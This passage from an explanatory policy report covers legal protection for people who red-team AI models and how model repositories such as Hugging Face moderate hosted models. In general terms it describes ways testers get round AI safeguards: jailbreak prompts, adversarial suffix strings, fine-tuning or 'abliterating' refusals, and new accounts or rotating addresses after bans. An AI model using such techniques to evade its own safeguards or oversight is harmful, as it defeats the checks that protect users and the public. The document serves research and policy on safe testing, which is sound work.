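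Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the order took effect immediately and that the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. Americans therefore lost access too, although the order did not cover them. An address or a payment card does not establish citizenship, and many requests come through other companies' software, so Anthropic may not know who is typing. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* notes that a business with such software might have to stop its own foreign employees from reaching the model, even indirectly through an automated agent. The firm calls the order the first known American use of export controls against a particular frontier model.

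The order was a response to a report that Amazon researchers had got past Fable 5's safeguards and used it to find software flaws. Anthropic says that several weaker models could find the same flaws. It has an obvious interest in saying so, but it named the models, which makes the claim easier to check. It also trained a new filter that blocked the technique more than 99% of the time, but the filter also blocked a larger number of harmless programming requests.

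On 26 June the government let a set of American organisations use Mythos 5 again, even though it was the less restricted version. Officials can review a short list of known organisations. Fable 5 had too many users to review, and they had to wait until the government lifted the controls altogether on 30 June. According to DW, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that this followed commitments from Anthropic on detecting and addressing security problems. Users worldwide then regained access at the same time, so the public was never screened by nationality.

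A restriction on certain users can work only if the provider has already recorded what distinguishes them. A government that wants to be able to limit a model to its own citizens or to licensed laboratories has to tell providers in advance what to check, and accept that every customer will lose privacy. It also has to decide how the rule applies to a company account with thousands of employees in many countries. Without that preparation, an order to block some of a popular model's users is likely to shut out all of them.

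## How can people who test models in good faith be protected?

A researcher with access to a model can lose it, or be sued, for making the model misbehave. The usual remedy is a researcher "safe harbour", a promise or law that protects people who test models in good faith from lawsuits, prosecution or loss of access. The term "safe harbour" is also used for the hosting exemption for platforms and for rules that treat a developer as obeying the law if it follows an approved standard. Granting one of these protections may not help people who need another. For example, a developer that follows an approved standard can still close the account of an outsider who exposes flaws in its model.

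### What a tester risks

Testing whether a chatbot will help write malware requires asking it to, which the company's terms usually forbid. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) points out that the terms of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and others prohibited many such tests, whatever the tester's purpose. Longpre and colleagues knew of cases in which OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended accounts during public-interest research.

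One of the co-authors, the artist Reid Southen, had shown that Midjourney's image generator could reproduce copyrighted material. Midjourney banned Southen twice and added a threat of legal action to its terms. Southen finished the project with two more accounts, which the company also closed without refunding the subscriptions.

Fear of suspension also changes what people study. Longpre and colleagues describe researchers who chose milder tests, such as text prompts instead of offensive images, or who shared their findings only with close contacts. These observations come from informal discussions among the authors and their colleagues, who had all chosen to do safety research. They are good evidence that the problem exists but cannot show how common it is, because the discussions did not include people who gave up such research altogether.

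A company could also sue a tester for breaking its terms of service, which may be a breach of contract. It could also sue under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main federal hacking law, which lets both companies and prosecutors act against people who access a computer without authorisation or exceed the access they were given. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that people allowed to use a system do not break this law merely by using it for a forbidden purpose. That helps testers with valid accounts, but the court left open whether a contract alone can limit someone's access, so a company could still argue that its terms did.

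The Justice Department announced in 2022 that it would no longer charge people under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act for good-faith security research, according to CyberScoop. The policy defines that research as the search for security flaws, so it may not protect someone who tests whether a model discriminates against job applicants. It also does not stop a company from suing.

*What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* (Disclose.io, 2026) found no safe harbour for AI-assisted security research in any of the ten US state frontier AI bills it reviewed. The bills regulate developers, but they could still affect research indirectly. Michigan's bill would require large developers to plan for "a cyberattack conducted by or assisted by a foundation model", and a cautious developer might respond by blocking security researchers who use its model to examine a system.

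### Why the Copyright Office refused an exemption

Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act prohibits circumventing technical measures that control access to copyrighted works, such as the encryption on a film disc. Every three years, the Librarian of Congress can exempt particular uses on the advice of the Register of Copyrights, who heads the Copyright Office. One exemption already covers good-faith security research. For the 2024 round, Jonathan Weiss petitioned for an exemption for research into bias in generative AI. Security groups and academics, including Longpre, asked the Office to extend the proposed exemption to research into other harmful outputs.

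Opponents replied that the request was far too broad and might cover DVD players with AI features. The Register narrowed it to models that companies run as online services, because the supporters' evidence was about those. In the U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024), the Register called the research valuable and probably non-infringing, but recommended against an exemption because Section 1201 did not seem to be what was hindering the researchers.

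| Obstacle | How researchers get round it | The Register's view |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts | Open a new account after a ban, or use a colleague's | Most district courts have held that using valid login details is not circumvention, though hacking the login system could be |
| Rate limits | Slow down requests automatically, or switch internet addresses | Slowing down is closer to obeying a limit than evading it, and switching addresses did not appear to defeat an access control |
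| Safeguards | Write "jailbreak" prompts that get past them, or fine-tune the model | The system processes a jailbreak like any other prompt, and the safeguards do not control access to a copyrighted work |

The evidence of harm was also thin. One research team had left Baidu's chatbot Ernie out of its main experiment because repeated jailbreak attempts led to suspension, but the team did not blame Section 1201. Southen had completed the Midjourney project despite the bans. Nobody gave a specific example of research that the law had stopped. The Register also worried that an unnecessary exemption could imply that similar research without an exemption was illegal.

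NTIA, which had studied open-weight models for the Biden administration, agreed about accounts and rate limits but supported an exemption. It thought using a jailbreak to extract a model's hidden instructions could count as circumvention, and it gave more weight to academics' statements that the law deterred them. The Register declined NTIA's request to interpret the existing security exemption more broadly and suggested Congress might wish to act. The Librarian adopted the Register's advice in full, according to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Final Rule Published in Ninth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding* (2024).

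The refusal partly helped researchers. Anyone sued over a jailbreak can now cite an official opinion that Section 1201 probably does not apply, although a court could disagree. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy, in *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office*, warns that the section probably still prohibits breaking encryption for AI research that is not about security. That could affect researchers who want to examine an encrypted model inside a phone app.

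In the next round, now under way, the Register intends to recommend renewing all but one of the existing exemptions, according to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle*. The renewals would include the exemption for security research, which would then last until October 2030. The Office has sorted the remaining petitions into ten classes. Supporters' first comments are due on 7 December 2026, opponents' comments in February 2027 and replies in March. To succeed where the 2024 petition failed, supporters of an exemption for AI research would need to name a project that somebody dropped or changed because of Section 1201.

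### A promise not to sue and a promise not to suspend

Companies wrote the terms that restrict this research, so they can also waive them. Longpre and colleagues asked them to make two voluntary promises.

Under the legal promise, a company would not sue or threaten anyone who does research in good faith and follows its disclosure policy. It would treat the research as authorised under the CFAA, make no claim under Section 1201, and waive any terms that prohibit the research. If someone else sued the researcher, the company would state that the research was done in good faith.

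Under the technical promise, which covers accounts, the company would make all reasonable efforts not to penalise researchers who follow the rules. It would offer an access programme with independent and timely review, let people appeal against suspensions, and restore accounts it had closed by mistake. It could not restrict research merely because the results might hurt its interests.

In return, researchers would test only the systems that the policy covers, report flaws promptly, and avoid disrupting services or harming users. They would keep dangerous details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days, or for longer if publishing them would be illegal. A researcher who came across someone else's private data would have to stop, report it at once and delete all copies.

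A company can waive its own legal claims against testers, but it cannot prevent a prosecution or a lawsuit by someone else. *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* (Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre, 2024) makes the case for protection to American policymakers, noting that Congress encourages companies to protect security research but not AI safety research. A statute can go further than a company's waiver. Since 2023, Belgian law has protected people who look for security flaws without the owner's permission, as long as they mean no harm, do no more than necessary, and promptly tell the owner and the national cybersecurity centre. A law for AI testing would need to cover harmful outputs as well as security flaws.

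### Would criminals claim to be researchers?

A fraudster could claim that a request for a convincing scam email was only a test. Longpre and colleagues reply that the protection would depend on what people did, which a court could examine afterwards. Someone who defrauded a victim, or found a flaw and never reported it, would have broken the conditions and would not be protected. Anything already illegal would remain illegal.

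This argument is convincing for the legal promise, because a company gives up little by agreeing not to sue people who harmed nobody and reported what they found. The technical promise is harder to keep, because a company has to decide whether to suspend an account while the suspicious requests are still arriving. At that point a careful researcher and a criminal may look the same, and a criminal could later file a trivial report as cover.

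Longpre's group suggests involving independent reviewers, either before testing or after a suspension. In the first version, a university, a non-profit or the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (a US programme that shares computing and data) would approve researchers, give them access through its own API keys and answer for any misuse traced to those keys. The University of Michigan has already acted as an intermediary for research on Meta's social media data. The company would no longer choose which individual critics get access, but it could still choose only friendly organisations as partners.

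In the second version, researchers would not need approval in advance. A company that suspended someone would have to apply published criteria, reply within a set time and give its reasons, ideally with an outside body reviewing the decision. This suits independent researchers better because they would not need an institution to vouch for them. The company could still suspend an account that looks dangerous, provided it corrects mistakes quickly.

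Limiting what a safe harbour covers would deal with much of the remaining risk. It could protect someone who gets a model to write attack code but not someone who runs the code on a stranger's computer. It could also cap the number of free requests. The Register pointed out that high-volume testing costs server owners money and might make it harder for them to offer cheap services.

Longpre and colleagues consider the most important condition to be that the company does not have sole discretion to decide who acted in good faith. In early 2024, both Meta and Anthropic reserved that right. A company with this discretion can deny protection to researchers whose findings embarrass it, which is when they need protection most.

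### What companies have promised

The 2024 survey covered seven companies. None fully met its standard for a legal safe harbour:

| Company | Legal safe harbour | Rewards for reporting security flaws | Explains enforcement to the user | Appeals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Partial | Yes | No | Partial |
| Google | No | Yes | Partial | No |
| Anthropic | Partial | No | No | No |
| Meta | Partial | Yes | No | No |
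| Cohere | Partial | No | No | No |
| Inflection | No | No | Partial | Partial |
| Midjourney | No | No | No | Partial |

Most existing promises covered traditional security problems, such as unauthorised access to accounts. OpenAI extended its own to "academic model safety research" after reading a draft of the proposal, although Longpre and colleagues still found the scope somewhat unclear.

Later programmes support some good-faith testing, but not all of it. In August 2024 Anthropic began offering invited testers up to $15,000 for jailbreaks that work across many dangerous subjects. The reward is useful, but the offer does not create a general right to test. IBM (2025) adopted a safe harbour limited to good-faith searches for a "security flaw or vulnerability". A racist answer from a chatbot would not obviously qualify. OpenAI similarly invites hackers to report vulnerabilities, bugs and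 security flaws, but that wording alone leaves it unclear whether other harmful behaviour is covered.

In January 2026 HackerOne (2026), which runs flaw-reporting programmes for other organisations, published a standard safe harbour for AI testing. It gives companies ready-made wording, and researchers who work on several companies' models would have fewer sets of rules to learn, but it protects nobody until a company adopts it. The general terms in HackerOne's *Safe Harbor* exclude research done for extortion and refer the two sides to common security practice if they disagree about good faith. This helps in an honest misunderstanding, but the terms do not name a neutral person to settle a dispute.

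### Reporting a flaw that affects several models

Software companies have well-established ways to receive reports of security flaws. AI flaws are harder to report, partly because the same attack can work on many models. Researchers cited in the Copyright Office's proceeding found that adding certain strings of seemingly random text to a forbidden request could get past a model's training, and they tested such attacks on ChatGPT, Claude 2 and Google's Bard. A tester who finds something similar has to contact every affected company, and a promise from one of them does not bind the others.

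*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., March 2025) proposes a standard form for flaw reports, so that a company can see which system is affected and how to reproduce the problem. It also calls for each developer to run a broad disclosure programme with legal protection, and for a shared centre to pass reports on to everyone concerned.

*FLARE-AI* (2026), a later paper on flaw reporting, still describes the existing catalogues as fragmented. The AI Incident Database collects harms that have become public. The AI Vulnerability Database accepts users' reports on security, ethics and performance. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, monitors incidents and hazards. For ordinary software, the CERT Coordination Center publishes flaw notices in a format that security tools can read automatically. A similar format for AI could help inference hosts update their filters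 on the day a warning arrives.

Companies may hesitate to pass such warnings to each other. American law broadly protects organisations from liability when they share cybersecurity information, but the Center for Cybersecurity Policy sees no equivalent safe harbour for sharing the results of AI testing. The simplest remedy would be to extend this protection to reports of dangerous model behaviour.

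### Testing a model with public weights

A researcher who downloads a model doesn't need an account that the developer could suspend. Longpre and colleagues found that much independent testing used Meta's Llama models for this reason, and the Register cited that finding in declining to extend the proposed exemption to models that researchers run themselves. The Register's reasoning also suggests that removing a model's refusals by fine-tuning does not violate Section 1201. Refusal training is unlikely to count as an effective lock, since even harmless fine-tuning can undo it by accident.

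Testers may still breach a model's licence. Ergo's terms prohibit users from deliberately bypassing its protections, but a worst-case test like the one OpenAI ran on gpt-oss begins by removing a model's refusals. On a plain reading, an outsider who ran the same test on Ergo would break the licence. Llama 2's licence also ended a user's rights if they used the model's outputs in intellectual property litigation, according to Longpre's group. A developer might then sue for breach of contract, or for copyright infringement if copyright law protects weights, which the Register considered unsettled.

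The MIT and Apache 2.0 licenses avoid this difficulty because they do not restrict testing. Developers that prefer custom terms could add one clause allowing good-faith safety research, including removing safeguards, as long as the tester does not distribute the altered model or use it to cause harm.

Some researchers deliberately train models to deceive users or give dangerous help, so that others can study how the behaviour arises and test ways to remove it. Publishing such a model's weights lets other scientists check the work but also gives the model to everyone else, so a safe harbour for testing should not automatically cover it. Researchers can often publish the method and the scores instead, or train the model on a harmless substitute, as Glarou and Jaggi did with medicine.

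A repository's moderators may mistake a harmless research model for a malicious one. Removing the model breaks the link that other scientists use to repeat the experiment, and suspending the uploader could take down unrelated work. The technical promise could therefore apply to repositories too. They could give researchers a reason for any removal or suspension and a quick appeal, and restrict downloads of a borderline file while they review it.

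Public weights also weaken the usual 90-day rule for disclosure, which gives a software company time to prepare a fix before attackers learn about the flaw. An attack on an open-weight model keeps working on old copies even after a fix. A 90-day delay may still give inference hosts time to add filters and likely targets time to prepare. After that, the researcher may need to publish a warning but withhold the exact method, especially if the flaw reveals dangerous knowledge that no filter can remove from private copies.

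### When the test itself is a crime

A company's promise does not protect someone whose test produces illegal material, and neither does using a private copy of the model. Longpre and colleagues note that knowingly prompting a model to create certain content can be a crime in some jurisdictions, even for safety testing, particularly with image and video models. Sexual images of children are the clearest case. US federal law has a defence for people who possess fewer than three such images and promptly destroy them or report them to the police, but it is of little use to someone who plans to generate hundreds to measure how often a safeguard fails.

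Researchers can do some of this work without creating or viewing child sexual abuse images. In 2023 David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory investigated LAION-5B, a public list of images that developers used to train image models. He compared digital fingerprints of the images with those of known abuse material, and a Canadian child-protection organisation helped confirm the matches. This method can show whether a model's training data included known abuse material, but not whether the finished model will produce new illegal images on request.

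Longpre and colleagues recommend that governments issue clear guidelines for good-faith testing and, where appropriate, create safe harbours from criminal law. A policy of not prosecuting good-faith testers would be quicker to introduce than a statute, but a later government could withdraw it just as quickly.

In November 2025 the British government proposed a statutory defence for testers. An amendment to its Crime and Policing Bill would let ministers authorise AI developers and child-protection organisations, such as the Internet Watch Foundation, to test whether models can produce child abuse images. The same bill would make it an offence to possess or distribute AI tools designed to make such images, with a maximum sentence of five years. The two measures belong together for open-weight models because, without the defence, a researcher who downloads a suspicious image model to examine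 it might commit a crime before testing it.

Limiting the defence to authorised testers is reasonable here because the tests create material that is illegal to possess, and testers need secure storage, rules for deleting the results and support for staff who see them. The same limit would be excessive for research into bias or ordinary jailbreaks. It excludes independent researchers, but they could refer suspicious models to an authorised organisation, which should be able to test derivatives as well as the developer's original model.

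## How do repositories police what they host, and what must they do by law?

On Hugging Face, every model has a page with its files, a licence, a discussion forum and a description called a model card. The site also offers Spaces. *Hugging Face*, a guide from Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, describes these as ready-to-use AI projects that people can try in a browser, mostly without writing code. When someone uses a Space, the model usually runs on computers that Hugging Face provides, so the company is doing much the same job as an inference host.

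### Why a model is harder to moderate than a picture

Models are harder to moderate than pictures. A moderator can judge a picture by looking at it, and once someone has identified it as illegal, software can compare its digital fingerprint with those of new uploads. A moderator can learn nothing from reading a file of weights, and a little fine-tuning changes the file's fingerprint. Gorwa and Veale (2024), in *Moderating Model Marketplaces*, add that a model may contain unlawful material and is also a tool whose output depends on its user.

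Models can memorise parts of their training data. Researchers test for this by giving a model the start of a passage from the data and checking whether it continues with the original words. In one study that Gorwa and Veale cite, the open language model GPT-J had memorised at least 1% of its training data. Gorwa and Veale argue that the law should treat a model that easily reproduces an illegal file like a compressed copy of that file, because otherwise people could use models to share such files without liability.

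Courts have reached different answers on whether a model's weights contain copies of the works it was trained on. In November 2025 the English High Court held in *Getty Images v Stability AI* that the image model Stable Diffusion was not an "infringing copy" because its weights did not store Getty's photographs. A week later, a Munich court held in *GEMA v OpenAI* that song lyrics memorised in a model's weights were copies. The Munich court had evidence that simple prompts made the model reproduce the lyrics.

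A model can also produce material that was not in its training data, such as a private person's life story assembled from scattered facts or a convincing imitation of someone's voice. The repository usually cannot see the training data, and even if it could, it might not be able to predict these outputs.

Moderators also have to decide whether to judge a model by what its maker intended, what people have done with it, or what it can do. Intention is the easiest to check because a model's name and description often reveal it, but an uploader can hide it by writing a harmless description. Staff have to monitor other websites to find actual misuse. Judging models by capability would require testing them, and could lead a repository to remove general-purpose image models that most people use lawfully.

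### How three platforms made their rules

Hugging Face had no policy for harmful models in June 2022, when the YouTuber Yannic Kilcher uploaded GPT-4chan. Kilcher had fine-tuned GPT-J on posts from a hateful message board, then let the model post there more than 30,000 times. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, at first proposed keeping the files online with stronger warnings and no browser demo. Staff later blocked access completely after failing to find a licence or access gate that would limit the model to research.

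By mid-2023 the company had a detailed policy, which lets it consider a model's origin, how its developers handle it and how people have used it. The policy bans all sexual content that involves minors or was created without the explicit consent of the people shown. Both bans were still in force in July 2026, according to a letter to the company from US Senator Maggie Hassan (Joint Economic Committee, 2026).

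The policy also prohibits models designed to break into computers, but Hugging Face enforces this rule unevenly. Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* that in July the site hosted more than 6,500 models whose tags indicated that their safeguards had been removed. In early October the company took down a version of GLM-5.3 labelled "abliterated for offensive cyber", where "abliterated" means stripped of refusals. It left up another abliterated GLM-5.3 from the same uploader, and one described as "built for offensive cybersecurity" from a different uploader. Hugging Face did not answer questions about why it treated them differently.

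If the label was the reason for the removal, an uploader can comply by changing a few words without changing the weights. But a ban on every model with its refusals removed would also affect lawful users. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who develops a tool for removing refusals, told Stokel-Walker that the process merely turns a model into "an answering machine". Defenders sometimes need a model that won't refuse, as Hugging Face's staff found after the July break-in.

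GitHub, the largest site for sharing software, faced a similar problem with hacking tools. In 2021 it removed code that demonstrated an attack on Exchange, the email software made by GitHub's owner, Microsoft. Criminals were already exploiting the flaws, but many security researchers objected to the removal because they routinely publish such code once a fix is available. GitHub released a draft policy for comment, then adopted a narrower one aimed at attackers who use GitHub's own servers to deliver malware. This was a sensible compromise for software, but it would do less to control models, because people can run them elsewhere.

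GitHub has had less success with image abuse. In 2019 it removed copies of DeepNude, a program that turned photographs of clothed women into fake nudes. Gorwa and Veale still found several copies there in late 2023. GitHub changed its rules in 2024 to prohibit projects designed or promoted for making intimate images of people without their consent.

Civitai, which specialises in image models, began in late 2022 with almost no moderation and terms of service that its staff had copied from a standard hosting contract. In 2023 it banned sexual images of real people and began checking uploaded pictures with Amazon's image-recognition software. Human reviewers looked at new pictures from any model that its uploader had marked as representing a real person, but uploaders could avoid this review by not marking the model. Civitai also let users offer rewards for models of particular people.

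Civitai's suppliers pushed it to restrict more content than its own policy had. 404 Media's *Civitai and OctoML Introduce Radical New Measures to Stop Abuse* reports that OctoML, Civitai's cloud provider, first blocked sexually explicit images and then stopped working with Civitai. Payment processors later pressured Civitai into banning all AI models of real people. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* reports that users then uploaded more than 5,000 of the banned models to Hugging Face. Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* found that the models were still there more than a week after that report.

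Those 5,000 were part of a much larger supply. *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025) examined models shared on Civitai and Hugging Face that imitate real people. It found nearly 35,000, with almost 15 million downloads, and 96% of the models targeted women, according to Fraunhofer AISEC's summary of the paper.

### Licences, gates, filters and public debate

Platforms often make a model harder to get instead of removing it. Hugging Face lets uploaders require people to log in, accept a licence and share their contact details before downloading. Nobody verifies those details, so Gorwa and Veale suggest that the gate may be "friction theatre". Meta used a stricter version for Llama 2, allowing downloads only by people whose email addresses were on its approved list. A platform can also hide a model from search results or switch off its browser demo, though these measures mainly deter casual users.

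Hugging Face also promises to act against uploads that break an applicable licence, so its moderators have to enforce terms written by thousands of developers. In 2023 it removed a model that generated singing in a synthetic version of Xi Jinping's voice, citing a clause in the underlying voice software's licence that prohibited political activity. The company published a redacted copy of the complaint, so outsiders could not tell whether it came from the software's developer, a government or someone else. In 2021 GitHub had received a demand to remove similar voice models on the grounds that they broke Chinese law, and it left many of them accessible from Europe.

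The singing Xi would count as legitimate satire in many countries, so enforcing every licence can mean suppressing lawful speech. Other licence terms are almost impossible for a repository to enforce. The OpenRAIL licences, which Hugging Face has promoted, prohibit uses such as predicting who will commit crimes, but moderators can see only the models people upload, not what others do with them afterwards.

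Automated filters can block certain words in a request or check an image before the user receives it, as long as whoever runs the model keeps the filters on. New images match no known fingerprint, so the filters have to classify them by their content, and they make mistakes. Civitai's users complained that its filters removed legitimate models and missed seriously abusive ones.

Hugging Face and GitHub have also debated some decisions in public. Kilcher could defend GPT-4chan on the model's page, where researchers and senior staff replied. Public debate makes moderators explain their decisions, but no company could hold one about each disputed model among three million. Repositories also don't have to allow debate, and when Hugging Face removed the singing models, it deleted their discussion pages too.

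### The AI Forensics study

*Unmoderated by Design* (Bouchaud and Semenzin, 2026), published in July 2026 by the European non-profit AI Forensics, is the most detailed outside study of Hugging Face's image tools. It examines how easily people could use Spaces to make sexual images of others without their consent.

The study started with the most-liked Spaces for 14 kinds of generative task, up to 100 for each. A language model, GLM-5.2, analyzed the source code of the nearly 500 that produce images or video. About 15 of them (3%) checked the output, and none checked the user's request or uploaded picture. Most of those 15 used a standard Stable Diffusion filter that blocks sexually explicit images. GLM-5.2 may have misread some of the code, but it would have to have missed a great many filters to change the overall result.

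A missing filter matters less if the model itself won't produce such images, so Bouchaud and Semenzin tested the models behind nine of the highest-ranked image-editing Spaces. They gave each model an AI-generated photograph of a woman and one plain request to make her topless, without jailbreaking. Seven of the nine complied. WIRED and others reported this as a test of nine Spaces, but according to the study, the researchers prompted the underlying models. Testing the Spaces would probably have given similar results, since hardly any had filters. Nine prominent models are too few to estimate what share of all image models would comply.

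To find out what people ask for, the researchers set up image-editing Spaces that recorded each request and returned an error message instead of a picture. They did not advertise these Spaces as sexual. In one week they collected 1,081 different requests in 33 languages. A language model sorted the requests into categories, and the researchers checked part of its work by hand.

| Finding | Share | Approximate number |
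|---|---|---|
| Sexual requests | 73% of all requests | 789 |
| Requests to undress or sexualise the person in the picture | 83% of sexual requests | 655 |
| Requests of that kind aimed at women | 95% of those 655 | 622 |
| Requests that targeted a minor | 6.7% of sexual requests | 53 |

Bouchaud and Semenzin call the 73% a lower bound because openly sexual Spaces would attract more such requests, but it may not be one. Every attempt failed, so some users probably reworded the same request several times, and the researchers kept no account details to count people. They also could not tell how many pictures showed real people. Still, a few unadvertised Spaces received around 50 requests for sexual images of children in a week, which is strong evidence of a serious problem.

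Hugging Face had not answered WIRED's questions when the magazine first reported the study, though some pages promoting undressing services disappeared after the magazine got in touch. According to Senator Hassan's letter two days later, the company had since acknowledged a "gap" in some developers' use of safeguards and said it was working on the problem. It also reportedly said that it was not technically possible to filter requests or scan outputs across the whole platform.

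That claim is plausible, because people who build Spaces write their own programs, which handle requests and images in many different ways. But Hugging Face does not need to filter every request to find the worst tools. The study's web page, AI Forensics' *Unmoderated by Design* (2026), describes a prototype from August that automatically tests whether a Space can produce these images. The group ran it on Hugging Face and found Spaces that could. Hugging Face could use a similar test on popular Spaces and ask their creators to add a filter.

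Politicians in two countries responded to the findings. Hassan asked how many such tools the company had identified and removed. *Hugging Face confronté au problème des modèles IA* (Loupia, 2026) reports that France's High Commissioner for Children, Sarah El Haïry, referred the matter to the European Commission, the police reporting service Pharos and the media regulator Arcom.

### How often model pages describe risks

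Moderators who judge a model by its page depend on what the uploader has written there. In *Responsible AI in the OSS*, Chakraborti, Prestoza and colleagues collected data on the roughly 700,000 models that Hugging Face hosted in June 2024. They excluded restricted models with private files and models that were not ready to use, leaving 456,545. Only 15.9% of these included documentation of how the developer had evaluated the model, and only 2.2% included a description of its risks or limitations.

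Many of the undocumented models are probably experiments that hardly anyone uses, so the figures do not show that 98% of downloads come without warnings. The study also left out restricted models, whose developers may be more careful than most. In a smaller group of 7,902 well-described open-source models, developers who reported evaluations were also much more likely to describe risks.

Among 789 models on Hugging Face's main language-model leaderboard, the higher a model scored, the less likely its developer was to document its risks. Chakraborti and colleagues suggest that competition for rank rewards performance and draws attention away from safety. A repository could counter this by excluding from its leaderboard any model whose page has no risk section, although developers could fill that section with generalities.

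### Which laws reach a stored model

Most of the relevant laws are about images or finished services. Their effect on a file of weights is often indirect:

| Law | What it does | Does it reach a stored model file? | Does it reach Spaces and sample images? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Digital Services Act | Makes hosts act on illegal content they know about | Yes, if another law makes the file illegal | Yes for sample images; less clear for what a Space generates |
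| US Section 230 | Protects hosts from most claims over users' uploads | Probably protects the host | Protects the host for most sample images; unsettled for Spaces |
| US Take It Down Act | Requires removal of intimate images within 48 hours of a valid request | No | Sample images, if the repository is a covered platform |
| UK offence on child abuse image tools | Punishes possessing or distributing tools designed for the purpose | Yes, if someone designed or adapted the model for it | Yes for such a Space; other laws cover the images |
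| EU ban on undressing systems | Prohibits AI systems built for this or lacking reasonable safeguards | Probably not by itself | Probably yes for a Space |

**The Digital Services Act** contains the EU's main liability exemption for hosts. A platform is not liable for illegal material that a user uploads if the platform doesn't know about it and acts quickly after finding out. The platform must give people a way to report such material, but a report establishes knowledge only if it is precise enough for a diligent company to recognise the illegality without a detailed legal investigation. Governments cannot require platforms to monitor everything they store.

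The EU's Digital Services Act defines illegal content as any information that breaks EU or national law, which is broad enough to include model weights. But what is illegal depends on other laws, and few of them address models. A complaint that a general image model could generate fake nude images of someone would therefore not normally oblige a repository to remove the model.

Repositories must also enforce their own terms diligently and proportionately, so a regulator could ask why a company that prohibits sexual deepfakes still hosts so many tools for making them. The Act's heaviest duties apply only to services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. GitHub reported 11 to 12 million in 2023, and Gorwa and Veale thought Hugging Face was probably smaller. They point out that visitor counts understate a repository's influence, because models affect most people through the much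 smaller number of developers who download them.

The exemption may not always cover a Space. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in *L'Oréal v eBay* (2011) that a marketplace can lose the exemption by playing an active role that gives it knowledge of, or control over, what users post. Renting out computers may not count as an active role, since ordinary web hosts also run their customers' programs. Promoting a particular Space would make the company's role more active.

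**Section 230**, part of a 1996 American law, bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provided. Uploaded weights appear to count as such information. Unlike the EU exemption, the protection generally continues even after the host learns about harmful material, which Gorwa and Veale call a "significant global anomaly". The protection does not cover federal crimes or intellectual property, and copyright owners have a separate procedure for demanding removal.

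The protection is less certain when a lawsuit concerns a company's own product. After a fatal car crash, a federal appeals court in *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021) let parents sue over the design of a feature that displayed a user's speed, because the claim did not depend on anything another person had posted. Someone harmed by an image made with a Space might argue that Hugging Face helped supply a defective tool. The company could answer that the Space's author wrote the program and a user requested the picture. That defence would be stronger for a file that people download and run elsewhere.

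**The Take It Down Act** (2025) makes it a federal crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones. Since May 2026, platforms have had to remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request from the person shown, and make reasonable efforts to remove identical copies. That person could use the law to have a sample picture removed from a model's page, but not to have the model that produced it removed. A repository might also argue that the removal rule doesn't apply to it, because the rule mainly covers services whose primary purpose is to give users a forum for their content.

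**Britain** comes closest to regulating the model file itself. Its existing law on indecent images of children covers data "capable of conversion into an indecent pseudo-photograph", and Gorwa and Veale think some generative models would qualify. The new offence in the Crime and Policing Bill more directly covers a model that someone has fine-tuned to make child abuse images, even if nobody has used it yet. The offence is much harder to apply to a general image model that can also produce such images, because the developer did not design the model for that. Britain also planned to ban undressing apps by the end of 2026, according to WIRED.

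**The EU's new ban** is part of the July 2026 changes to the AI Act and was due to apply from 2 December. It prohibits AI systems designed to make child abuse images or sexual images of people without their consent, and systems that lack reasonable safeguards against producing such images. The safeguards rule matters more for Hugging Face, because most of the Spaces that Bouchaud and Semenzin examined were presented as ordinary image editors.

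Stan (2026) points out in *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds* that the ban may still miss the models behind those Spaces. The AI Act treats a model as one component of a system, which also needs something like the user interface that a Space has and a file of weights lacks. The ban is aimed at developers and users, so the first target would be the Space's author, who may be anonymous or outside Europe.

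Regulators could then turn to the repository. Gorwa and Veale note that general EU product-safety powers, which also apply under the AI Act, let authorities order online intermediaries to take down products and to cooperate in reducing harm. Such an order could close a Space, but if the underlying weights stayed online, someone else could use them to open another.

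## What further checks could repositories and cloud hosts be required to make?

A repository's best chance to check a model is before anyone downloads it, while an inference host can keep checking customers and their requests for as long as they use the service. Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose members include AI companies and campaign groups, recommends in its *Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment* (2024) that inference hosts monitor use directly. It recommends that repositories act on reports of abuse and make harmful models harder to find.

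Lawmakers could require much more, from a form that every uploader fills in to the removal of a model on a government's orders.

### Documentation and family trees

The lightest requirement would be to refuse an upload until its page describes the model's training data, test results, limitations and intended uses. Software can check that every field is filled in. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) proposes a template designed to match the documentation that the EU's AI Act requires from many developers. Only about 2% of the Hugging Face models that Chakraborti and colleagues examined had descriptions of their risks, so even a simple form could add a lot of information. The check would catch careless uploaders, but dishonest ones could paste in generalities or another model's description.

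A repository could also require the uploader of a derivative model to name its parent. A model that only shares another model's design or code would not count as a derivative under the definition in *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025).

Hugging Face's existing records of which models came from which are incomplete, so *Identifying Disruptive Models in the Open-Source LLM Community* (2026) had to combine several kinds of information from each model's page to reconstruct them. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025), which analysed 1.86 million models on the site, found 146 derivatives of a single IBM language model. With good records, the repository could warn the makers of all 146 at once if IBM discovered a dangerous flaw in the original. But an uploader who wants to hide a model's origin can leave the parent-model field blank or name the wrong model.

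### Uploader identity and unsafe files

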